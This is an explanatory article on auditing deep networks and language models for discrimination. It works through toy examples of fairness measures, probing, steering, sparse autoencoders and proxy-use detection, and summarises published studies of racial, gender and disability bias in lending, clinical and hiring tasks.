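# Checking the internals of deep networks for discrimination, and keeping the result valid as the model changes

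## What is being checked, and what access the check needs

A discrimination audit of an automated decision system checks whether the system treats people worse because of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law or the audit forbids a decision to depend. Lenders, insurers, landlords and employers use such systems, and regulators and claimants have begun to challenge them. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, found 15 enforcement actions in the United States, in areas including tenant screening, insurance claims, job applications and a drugstore chain's use of face recognition. These systems increasingly contain deep networks, which are programs that learn their decision rules from past data instead of having a programmer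 write them.

An auditor can test a network from outside by sending in applications and comparing the answers. An auditor can also examine its internals to try to show that nothing inside it amounts to discrimination, or that the developer has removed whatever did. Examining the internals takes more skill and more cooperation from the network's owner, but it can establish some things that outside testing cannot. What more it can establish depends on the exact wording of the claim.

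### How a network turns an application into a decision

A network works only on numbers, so an application first becomes a list of numbers, called inputs: income, debts, years at the present address, and a 1 or a 0 for each possible postcode. The first layer of the network multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights.

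A toy network with two inputs, income and debt in tens of thousands, shows the whole procedure. The first layer has two units. The first computes 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1, and the second computes debt − income. Each unit then replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). For an applicant with income 3 and debt 1, the first unit gives 2 and the second gives 0, because 1 − 3 is negative. The last layer takes the first unit's value, subtracts twice the second's, and then subtracts 1, which gives 1. The network approves a loan when this output is zero or above, so the applicant gets the loan. If the debt were 2 instead, both units would give 0, the output would be −1, and the network would refuse the loan.

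The 2 and the 0 are activations, and the list (2, 0) is the applicant's representation at that layer. (Engineers call the added constants "biases", which here has nothing to do with discrimination.) ReLU keeps the layers from reducing to a single weighted sum. It also means that different applicants in effect go through different formulas, depending on which units come out at zero. Networks in real use have many more units and layers but the same basic structure. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, describes a network with an input layer, several hidden layers and an output layer whose sign gives the yes or no.

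A program, not a person, sets weights such as the 2 and the −3. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the screener, which scores an applicant, from the trainer, which produces the screener. People tend to confuse the two. People choose which past cases to give the trainer, which outcome to predict and which fields to offer. The trainer then starts from arbitrary weights, compares the outputs with what happened in the past cases, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a great many times. The resulting screener contains no written rule, so even if its weights amount to refusing people from a certain postcode, a reader of the program will find no line that does this.

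### Reading it, running it, proving things about it

There are three places to look for discrimination: the training data, the outputs and the algorithm itself.

The data can be biased before training starts. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the New York police's stop-and-frisk records for 2004 to 2012, in which 83% of stops were of black or Hispanic people, who made up 52% of the city's residents. A network trained on those records would associate traits common in those groups with the stops that prevented crime, because the police had stopped so many of their members. Similarly, an employer who trains a network to predict whom its managers used to hire builds the managers' prejudices into it. An auditor who finds such a flaw in the data has found a likely cause of discrimination, but still has to show that the model discriminates. *From Transparency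 to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the same data can produce many different models, which may differ in fairness.

Outputs are evidence about the actual model, but they cover only the cases somebody tried. Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, compare this "dynamic" method with the "static" method of reading the code without running it, and they are not very hopeful about reading code either. The Heartbleed security flaw, a common kind of programming error, remained for two years in code that anyone could inspect. Reading code is even less informative for machine learning, because the source code shows only the method of learning, not the rule it produced.

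Kleinberg and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code. They call this "a mathematical impossibility" and write, "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it." If this held without qualification, auditing the inside of a network would be pointless.

That claim needs a qualification. The closest mathematical result is Rice's theorem, which Kroll and colleagues also discuss. By this theorem, no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem depends on including every possible program, because a program with loops may run for ever and no general method can tell in advance which ones will. An ordinary layered ReLU network, once trained, has no such loops. It performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons with zero, and stops.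 *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) notes that one can often write such a network, together with its cut-off, entirely in linear arithmetic.

The toy network never refuses an applicant whose income is at least 4 and whose debt is at most 1. For all such people the first unit gives at least 8 − 3 − 1 = 4, the other gives 0, and the output is at least 3. This proves the result for infinitely many applicants without running the network on any of them. For larger networks, a solver (a program that searches systems of such constraints) does the algebra. As *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes, the solver either certifies the network or returns a counterexample, a pair of applicants on whom the property fails. This can take a lot of computation. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proves that deciding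 its version of fairness is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every case, but argues that practical cases should be manageable.

This does not undermine how Kleinberg and colleagues use their claim. They want to show that a court can trace a gap in hiring to its source by examining the data and probing the outputs, which does not require reading the weights. But their argument does not rule out proving things about the weights.

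### Four claims an auditor might make

"The network does not discriminate" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

An auditor may claim that the network does not receive the protected attribute, meaning that no input field holds it. Kroll and colleagues use the exclusion of an input as their simple example of a property that a decision-maker can certify. This is the weakest of the four claims, because a permitted field may be a proxy, which carries information about the attribute. Fields can also do this jointly when none does it alone. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, equal shares of women and men own pets, so pet ownership alone carries no information about sex. But if pet ownership is correlated with salary among men and not among women, the two fields together predict an applicant's sex better than salary alone.

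A stronger claim is that the network does not represent the attribute, so that nobody could infer it from the activations at any layer. A network that receives only pet ownership and salary may still compute an intermediate value that correlates with sex. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the activations.

Another claim to check is that the network does not use the attribute, meaning that changing the attribute alone never changes a decision. A network can receive an attribute without using it, as in Kroll and colleagues' example of a hiring system that takes applicants' gender as an input only to keep statistics. It can also represent an attribute without using it, if later layers give that representation a weight of zero. A network with no sex field can still infer sex from the wording of a CV and mark women down. This is using sex in the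 ordinary sense, but a test that changes only the recorded field cannot detect it. An auditor who reports "no use" should therefore say whether this covers only the recorded field or also what the network infers about the attribute.

The last claim is that the network does not produce unequal results across groups of real applicants. This can be false even when the network neither receives nor uses the attribute. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if one group went to poorer schools, a well-calibrated predictor of college grades will score that group lower on average, however it treats race. Equal results may also depend on using the attribute. Where teachers write weaker letters for pupils of one race, only an algorithm with access to race can correct for it. But if the network does not represent the attribute at all, the groups' approval rates must be equal, because the network computes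 its decision from activations that carry no information about an applicant's group.

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is roughly intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm that needs no proof of intent. Chien and colleagues warn that research on fairness often simplifies the law by matching the first to "use" and the second to "unequal results".

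### The measures, and one worked case

Write x for an applicant's list of inputs and f(x) for the network's output, with approval when f(x) ≥ 0. Individual fairness, as verifiers use the term, is then this condition:

for every two applicants x and x′ who agree in all fields except the protected ones, f(x) ≥ 0 exactly when f(x′) ≥ 0.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* adds a tolerance: the two applicants may also differ in a permitted field j by up to a small amount εⱼ, such as a few years of age. This makes the condition much harder to meet, because any network that approves some people and refuses others has a cut-off somewhere, and two applicants just either side of it may differ only slightly in income. The pair counts as a violation even if the protected attribute played no part. An auditor should therefore ask which tolerance a result assumes and which applicants it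 covers. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes local individual fairness, which often covers only regions around given applicants, from global individual fairness, which covers the entire input space.

The group measures are differences between rates:

statistical parity gap = P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)

true-positive gap = P(approved | would repay, group A) − P(approved | would repay, group B)

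false-positive gap = P(approved | would not repay, group A) − P(approved | would not repay, group B)

The last two are the error-rate gaps. The parity gap needs only decisions and group membership, but *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that the error-rate gaps also need the true answers. In lending, some of those answers are permanently missing because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and say it has had little systematic study.

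Suppose 500 people apply from each of two groups. The network approves 300 from group A and 200 from group B. The auditor flips the group field on every application, runs all 1,000 again, and no decision changes. The network passes individual fairness on these applicants, but its parity gap is 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points.

Both findings are correct, and the postcode explains them. Suppose there are two districts, North and South, and the network approves everyone in the North and refuses everyone in the South. 300 people in group A live in the North, compared with 200 in group B. The group field has no effect on the network's decisions, so flipping it changes nothing, and the gap arises because more of group A lives in the North. If an audit team could read the network's weights, it could show that flipping the field changes nothing for any possible applicant, not just these 1,000 people,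 but the gap would still be 20 points.

The error-rate gaps also depend on who would repay. Suppose 250 people in each group would repay, of whom 200 in group A and 125 in group B live in the North. The true-positive rates are then 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 points. The false-positive rates are 40% (100 of 250) and 30% (75 of 250), a gap of 10 points. Across the four measures, the same network's unfairness ranges from zero to 30 points.

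The opposite case is just as easy to build. If the network approves 100 extra people from the South because they belong to group B, the parity gap falls to zero, but individual fairness fails for each of those 100 people.

Arithmetic can't determine whether a lender may rely on the postcode. Kroll and colleagues say that postcodes can indicate race but can also reflect differences in local policy that a lender has good reason to consider. Chockler and Halpern would have a regulator decide which inputs are "allowed" despite their link to a protected attribute, and would then test the others. Their preliminary test measures how far knowing a field shifts the probability of belonging to a group, in units of the attribute's standard deviation. Here half of all applicants belong to group A, but 60% of those in the North do. The standard deviation of an even two-way split is 0.5, so the postcode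 scores (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2. The definition leaves the threshold to the regulator, and the postcode would be a forbidden proxy at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.3.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is a well-known case of a proxy problem. In 2014, an Amazon team began building programs to score job applicants from one to five stars (Dastin, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Reuters, 2018). The models had learned from CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men, and in 2015 it emerged that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges (Goodman, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*).

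Amazon edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, Amazon had abandoned the project by early 2017 because it could not ensure that the tool would not learn other ways of discriminating. These accounts all go back to the Reuters report, which relied on five people familiar with the work. Amazon's position is that it never used the algorithm, according to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023).

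The edit supported only the claim that the listed terms no longer affected the score. It did not change the training data, which rewarded resemblance to a mostly male workforce. Any other detail more common on men's CVs than on women's could therefore still act as a proxy for gender. One possible example is length of time in previous posts, which Kroll and colleagues name as a known proxy for gender in hiring. Amazon had no assurance about the details that nobody had thought to list. Checking accuracy might not have helped either, because, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* also notes, the tool was not necessarily less accurate for women than for men.

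### Which access supports which claim

Black-box access lets an auditor only choose inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights and activations and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is anything between the two. Casper and colleagues put training data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because an auditor may have the weights without knowing how the developer produced them.

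| Claim | Training data alone | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not receive the attribute | Shows what the developer collected, not what the model takes in | Rests on the owner's account of the input fields | Settles it, given also the code that fills the fields |
| Does not represent it | Shows that proxies exist | Unequal approval rates can refute it; equal ones do not prove it | Probes can look for it in every layer |
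| Does not use it | No evidence about this model | One flipped pair can refute it; proof needs every possible input | A solver can prove it for all inputs, if the network is not too large |
| Does not produce unequal results | Shows gaps in past decisions only | Can estimate the gap on real applicants | Can estimate it too, and still needs real applicants |

The need to try every possible input limits black-box testing of use. An auditor could try all of the roughly one million possible combinations of answers to a form with 20 yes-or-no questions, but a form with 40 has about a trillion.

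The bottom row of the table is easy to overlook, but a parity gap depends on the population as well as the network. If both groups of applicants were spread across districts in the same proportions, the postcode network's gap would vanish with no change to its weights. Someone who has all the weights but no data on applicants therefore cannot compute the gap.

This partly settles a dispute over how much access auditors should have. Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the minimum, because it yields evidence about the model in use, protects trade secrets, and allows one procedure to work for many kinds of model. They accept that it can miss some things, including developers' intentions, but think that access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that a system can pass simple statistical tests and still have undesirable biases in its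 underlying reasoning, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on just those cases. Cen and Alur have the stronger argument for claims of unequal results, since those claims are about outputs. Casper and colleagues are plainly right when the check concerns what a network represents, or when it must prove non-use for anything beyond a small form.

A little extra access can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compared audits of the parity gap in which the auditor saw only decisions with audits in which the auditor saw the raw number behind each decision. For one model, access to the raw numbers cut the average number of queries from 2,349 to 708. However, the audits that used raw numbers measured only a stand-in for the gap in decisions.

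Some owners will not cooperate. Others will supply incomplete records, which Chien and colleagues report is common among companies under investigation, whether through poor documentation or on purpose. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* therefore treats only the answers to the auditor's own queries as trustworthy and disregards whatever the owner provides. This is prudent for an outside audit, but an inside audit cannot do the same because the owner supplies the weights.

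### When nobody recorded the group

Most of these checks require knowing which group each applicant belongs to, but often nobody has that information. Chien and colleagues report that Allstate, an American insurer that faced a claim over racially discriminatory premiums, kept no record of its policyholders' race, so the parties to the 2007 settlement could not notify the people it might cover. Without such records, an auditor cannot compute a parity gap or train a probe. The auditor can still flip the attribute on invented applicants, but only if the network has a field for it.

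The common remedy is to estimate which group each person belongs to. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding combines a person's surname and address with census data to give a probability for each race or ethnicity. The US government's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements specifies a privacy-enhanced version of this method for measuring disparities.

Estimating applicants' groups can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the estimate is right for 80% of each group among the same 1,000 applicants, and its errors are unrelated to the decisions. The people labelled A are then 400 real members of A and 100 of B, of whom the network approves 240 + 40 = 280, or 56%. It approves 44% of those labelled B, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. But if the estimates and the decisions both rely on addresses, the errors are related to the decisions. In the extreme case,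 an auditor who guessed the group from the district alone would label everyone in the North A and everyone in the South B, and report a gap of 100 points.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the city's rules bar the audit from using inferred data on race or sex. Cen and Alur explain that the analysis therefore leaves out applicants who did not state their race or sex, even where the tool itself infers it. If too few applicants remain for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data, such as invented applicants, and must explain how the data was produced. Under Chockler and Halpern's proposal, the regulator would require the bank to ask every applicant for the protected attributes and to tell them that their answers will not affect the decision, which would avoid the problem of missing data.

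## Finding a protected attribute inside the network and testing whether decisions use it

An auditor can check in four steps whether a network represents a protected attribute and whether its decisions use it. The auditor runs data on applicants whose group is on record through the network and saves their representations, trains a probe to predict the group from them, and compares the probe with a control to rule out success by chance. These three steps show only whether the network represents the attribute. The fourth step, an intervention, tests whether decisions use it. The auditor alters the part of the representation that carries the attribute, runs the remaining layers, and counts the decisions that change.

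### Training a probe and checking it

A network that takes a form with fixed fields computes one representation per applicant at each layer. Most recent studies of this kind instead examine language models, the networks behind chatbots. A lender or employer can instruct a language model in plain words to assess an application. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a representation for every token at every layer. It then computes a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. An auditor can restrict the answer to two tokens, one for approval and one for refusal, and compare their logits.

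The auditor has to choose which tokens' representations to save. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) uses the last token of each mortgage application, because information from the whole text has reached it. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) takes the highest value of each measured feature across all the tokens in a patient's notes. An attribute that is easy to find in one layer or token may be hard to find in another, so the auditor should record which ones were searched.

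A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and guesses group A if the sum passes a cut-off. The auditor fits the weights on some applicants and measures accuracy on others, because a language model's representation can have thousands of activations. With 4,000 activations per applicant, a linear probe can almost always sort the 1,000 applicants used to fit it perfectly into any two groups, even groups drawn at random.

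The probe's accuracy on new applicants still needs a baseline. If 85% of applicants belong to group A, always guessing "A" is right 85% of the time. The auditor can also shuffle the group labels and retrain the probe. If the retrained probe still beats a constant guess on new applicants, the test has a fault, such as the same person appearing in both the training and test sets. Another control is to train a probe on the raw inputs. If the postcode field predicts the group as well as the tenth layer does, the network may only be passing on information already in the form.

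### Why an accurate probe does not prove use

In a hypothetical example, a network processes 1,000 applicants, 500 each from groups A and B, and one of its layers has two units, r and s. Unit s is 1 for 450 people in group A and 50 in group B, and 0 for everyone else. A probe that guesses A when s is 1 and B otherwise is right about 450 members of each group, so it is 90% accurate, compared with 50% for always guessing the same group.

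The last layer computes r − 2 + 0 × s, and the network approves when the result is zero or above. The auditor changes s from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1 for every applicant, leaves r alone, and runs the last layer again. The weight on s is zero, so all the outputs and all 1,000 decisions stay the same.

A second network has the same early layers, but its last layer computes r − 2 + s. The probe is again 90% accurate because the activations are the same. But an applicant whose r is at least 1 and below 2 now gets the loan only if s is 1. If 200 applicants fall in that range, the intervention changes 200 decisions.

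Networks like the first are quite likely in practice. A language model has to carry a person's sex forward to write "he" or "she" correctly later, whether or not the loan decision uses it. But the intervention cleared only s. If r is lower on average in group B, perhaps because it depends on the postcode, the first network disadvantages group B through r, and the auditor has to test for that separately.

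### Interventions need a control too

Interventions can also produce false alarms. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they kept the original gender and reworded one sentence of each question, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. An auditor who ran only the first test would have reported that the model depended heavily on gender, even though a harmless rewording changed almost as many answers.

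Their remedy is to write a second set of edits that keep the meaning and change a similar share of the tokens, then test whether the targeted edits have a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues applied this to an earlier study of clinical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests reached statistical significance. Chance alone would produce about six at the conventional 5% level. The method did find a clear gender bias in a consistent direction on a task of classifying people's occupations from their biographies. Comparing probabilities was also far more sensitive than counting changed answers, because a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85% doesn't change the answer.

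These edits were to the text, but the same reasoning applies to edits to activations. The obvious control there is to move the activations the same distance in a direction unrelated to the attribute.

### The difference between group means

The simplest way to locate an attribute is to average the representations of each group and subtract one average from the other. In the two-unit example, s averages 0.9 in group A and 0.1 in group B. If r has the same average in both, the difference is 0 for r and 0.8 for s, which points straight at s. Adding this difference to an applicant's representation moves the applicant towards group A, and subtracting it moves the applicant towards group B. Researchers call this steering. (Karvonen and Marks have edited race and gender directions to reduce bias, which is a matter of removal, not detection.)

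Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 48 layers, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications they had written. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The two decisions differed in 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. These 22 pairs violate the strict definition of individual fairness, but the differences do not noticeably favour either group.

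The difference between the group means grew from almost nothing at the first layer to a length of about 1,200 at the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 at the last. The paper describes this as the model amplifying the demographic signal and then suppressing it. That reading needs some caution, because the difference was about 1% of the size of the representations both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Between those layers, it grew roughly in proportion to the representations themselves.

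They then steered the decisions by pushing the representations of 32 approved applications with white names towards the Black average. At layers 18 to 24, the strongest push turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Pushing refused applications with Black names towards the white average rarely produced an approval. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, steering instead worked best on applications with Black names.

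How much this proves depends on the size of the push. A push of strength 1 would equal the average difference that changing the name makes, and in the 1,500 pairs that difference changed very few decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann tested strengths from 5 to 40. At 40, the push is around 40% of the size of the representation. Their experiment therefore shows that race-related information could sway this model's decisions if it were amplified, but not that the model uses race on ordinary applications.

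Some of the refusals may also have occurred because steering disrupted the network. Gemma-3 refused about 73% of applications before steering, and a badly disrupted network may default to its most common answer. Steering can cause such severe disruption. In a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, it pushed the combined probability of the two permitted answers below one half.

Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test in which both names in a pair came from the same racial group. The differences between means were much smaller, and steering with them flipped far fewer decisions. This shows that not every change of name produces an equally large difference. But a smaller difference multiplied by the same strength is also a weaker push, so the placebo does not separate the effect of direction from the effect of length. The same problem affects their finding that the difference from layer 46, inserted at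 layer 24, flipped every approval at a strength of only 10, because the layer-46 difference is much longer than layer 24's own.

### Sparse autoencoders

Comparing means requires the auditor to know in advance which attribute to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a more open-ended tool. It is a second network that rewrites a representation h as a long list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original:

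h ≈ W z + b

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is a constant. Training penalises poor reconstruction and a large number of active features, in the hope that each feature will represent one recognisable thing. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, or by having another language model describe it from those passages.

Feature descriptions need checking against the kind of text in the audit. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature labelled as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs was active on heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. They had the features described again from clinical text before relying on the labels.

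The study used two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and autoencoders with about 16,000 features. It trained a linear probe on the features to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, so the probe had to rely mostly on other information. In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African American identity. When one Black and one white patient were picked at random, this feature was higher for the Black patient 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, where chance would give 50%. The feature was also active on text about incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use.

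Ahsan and Wallace then raised the feature while the models judged, from 500 summaries of hospital stays, whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising the corresponding feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the cause. These effects are probably close to the largest the feature can produce, because Ahsan and Wallace chose how strongly to raise it by looking for the most "yes" answers at an acceptable quality of text on 100 other summaries.

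Setting a feature to zero, called ablation, is a better test of whether a model ordinarily uses it, because ablation removes what is there and adds nothing. In a simple task, inventing a patient with cocaine abuse, ablation reduced the share of cases in which the smaller model made the patient Black from 88% to 46%. It had almost no effect in more realistic tasks, where the models read notes or case descriptions that stated the patient's race and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. The models' yes-or-no scores differed by race in all five comparisons. Removing every race-related feature the researchers could identify, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, changed the scores by between 0.01% and 2.9%. The racial difference stayed the same in three comparisons and fell slightly in the other two, by 0.03 from 0.18 and by 0.05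 from 0.51.

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic tasks race is spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. There may also have been less of a race effect to remove than it seemed. Some of their comparisons used Q-Pain, a set of cases about pain treatment. Yang and colleagues, including Wallace, reran an earlier analysis of Q-Pain with harmless rewordings as a control, and the rewordings produced matching effects for four of the five significant demographic effects in that analysis.

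Tripathy and Buckmann had even less success with autoencoders. They ranked the features in four layers of Gemma-3 by how strongly they varied with the applicant's race, after controlling for credit score, income and the other financial details. None of the highest-ranked features had a racial meaning, although steering had flipped decisions in the same model.

### What both methods can miss

The difference between two groups' mean activations on a unit can be zero even when the unit's value determines each person's group. Suppose a unit outputs −1 for half of group A, +1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in group B. Both groups average 0, but a later layer can separate them perfectly by distinguishing 0 from ±1.

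An attribute can also be spread over many directions, each of which looks harmless. If 101 units each match the applicant's group 60% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time. Removing any one unit, or any seven, would hardly reduce that accuracy, so an auditor who tested the units one at a time would conclude that none mattered.

A network can also represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units, so that a single unit takes part in many features. This is the usual reason for using a sparse autoencoder instead of inspecting units directly, but the autoencoder can separate only the combinations it has learned. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that their autoencoder, with about 16,000 features, may have been too small to isolate race.

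Researchers disagree about how much representations are shared among neurons. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire has argued that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, partly because cutting the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If this holds for the models auditors examine, inspecting single neurons will become more useful, but an attribute spread thinly over a hundred neurons will still be hard to see.

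The last difficulty is recognising a proxy once it has been found. Ahsan and Wallace chose which features to remove by reading their descriptions for mentions of race or ethnicity. This method would have missed a feature described as "admission after a police encounter", however closely it tracked race. Tripathy and Buckmann ranked features by their association with race, but set the results aside because the features had no racial meaning. That was reasonable for research into where the model stores race, but an auditor should keep the ranked features, because one that varies with race and seems to be about something else may be a proxy.

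### Searching for proxy use

Tests that start from a recorded field do not solve this problem. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, measured how steeply a network's output changes with the protected field (the derivative). This is quick to compute, but they acknowledge that it misses proxies, just as flipping the field does.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define a program as having proxy use of a protected attribute if some intermediate result in its calculation is associated with the attribute and also influences the outcome. The definition does not depend on what the intermediate result appears to mean.

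To make this exact, they split the program in two. The first part computes an intermediate result U from a person's inputs, and the second computes the decision from U and the inputs. With Z for the protected attribute, the association is:

d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U | Z) + H(Z | U)] / H(U, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(U | Z) is the uncertainty left about U when Z is known, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The association is 1 when each determines the other and 0 when they are independent. The influence of U is the probability that a decision changes when one person's U is replaced by a randomly chosen person's and the first person's other inputs stay the same. The auditor sets a threshold ε for association and δ for influence, and a violation must reach both.

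The test requires the intermediate result to predict race and race to predict the intermediate result. Enough inputs taken together can nearly always predict race, so a test that required only the first would flag almost every model. Requiring the second as well narrows the search to the part of the calculation that corresponds to race.

The postcode network from the previous section approves everyone in the North and refuses everyone in the South. For U = "lives in the North", the influence is 0.5, because a randomly chosen other person lives in the other district half the time, and the decision then changes. The association is only about 0.015, so an auditor who set ε at 0.05 would pass this network despite its parity gap of 20 percentage points. Auditors should work out how large a gap ε would allow before choosing it.

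The definition works much better for deliberate concealment. In a case adapted from Datta and colleagues, a bank has no race field, but the districts it serves are completely segregated. It offers loans to people in white districts who are keen to borrow and to people in Black districts who are not. If half of each group is keen, the bank makes offers to 50% of each and the parity gap is zero. However, the Black applicants who receive offers are the least likely to accept. Inside the program, the condition "lives in a white district" has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5, so the search finds it immediately.

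The search program goes through every sub-expression of the model, computes its value for each person in a data set, and tabulates the values against the protected attribute. It then swaps values between random pairs of people to estimate how much the sub-expression influences the model's decisions. The authors use a standard bound, under which 738 random pairs are enough to estimate the influence to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. They prove that the search finds every case of proxy use, as they define it, and reports no false ones. A person then decides whether each case is acceptable, since the law may excuse a proxy that serves a business necessity.

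This guarantee is hard to carry over to deep networks. Datta and colleagues implemented their search on simpler models, such as decision trees, random forests and logistic regression. Their method treats any selection of terms from a sum as a possible proxy, because the order of addition does not matter. A single unit that adds 1,000 terms has 2^1000 such selections, which is too many to check. An auditor of a deep network can still apply the two tests to single units, probe directions or autoencoder features, but can no longer be sure of finding every proxy. Even in simpler models, the search checks one expression at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that matter only together.

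The result also depends on how the program is written. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on how inputs map to outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once, so their definition refers to the program's text. Two models that make identical decisions can therefore receive different verdicts. This is awkward for a regulator, but it seems worth accepting in order to catch the bank in the example.

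### Race, gender and disability in 29 language models

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested the choices of 29 models on a large scale and took a measurement inside some of them. They generated CVs for 177 occupations in the United States and made eight versions of each, one stating each combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. Because the paired candidates also differed in qualifications, a regression separated the weight on each qualification from the weight on each demographic label.

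Nine of the models had only pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text. The other 20 had also gone through alignment training, which adapts a model to follow instructions and human norms. The aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. If a model had to choose between a woman and an otherwise identical man, it would pick the woman about 53 times in 100. All three effects are uses of a protected attribute, including the two that favour women and Black candidates. Human employers have tended to disadvantage Black candidates and now slightly favour women.

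To isolate the effect of alignment, Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their own pre-trained versions. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. But the pre-trained models hardly responded to anything in the CVs, and alignment also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. Dividing the demographic weights by the weight on a year of education gives a rather different picture:

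| Label on the CV | Effect on selection, 20 aligned models | Worth in years of education, before alignment | Worth in years of education, after alignment | Internal shift at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +13% | +1.2 | +1.3 | +0.267 |
| Black | +8% | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.440 |
| Disabled | −6% | −1.6 | −0.9 | −0.083 |

The two middle columns cover the ten matched comparisons. Alignment increased the penalty for disability in absolute terms, but reduced it relative to the effects of education and every other qualification in the study. The absolute figure is more useful to a disabled applicant who wants to know the chance of losing a job to an otherwise identical rival. The relative figure is better for judging whether alignment increased the effect of disability in particular or made the models respond more strongly to everything.

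The last column comes from measurements inside Olmo-3-32B, whose training data is public. Each of 1,770 pairs of candidates went through the model twice, with one label on the first candidate changed between runs. At each layer, the resulting change in the last token's representation was measured along the direction that separates the answer "1" from the answer "2". A positive value means that the label pushes the model towards choosing that candidate. The same measurement from the pre-trained version was then subtracted. All three shifts were near zero in the early layers and separated in the deeper layers.

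This measurement says more about use than a probe does, because it counts only the part of the change that points towards a decision. But it is still only an observation of what a layer contains, and later layers can cancel that. The choice of layers also matters. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive (+0.049), though lower than for gender (+0.094) and race (+0.184). An auditor who saw only these averages would not have learned that alignment pushed against disabled candidates at the end of the network. Disability also had the lowest average shift in the two other models measured this way.

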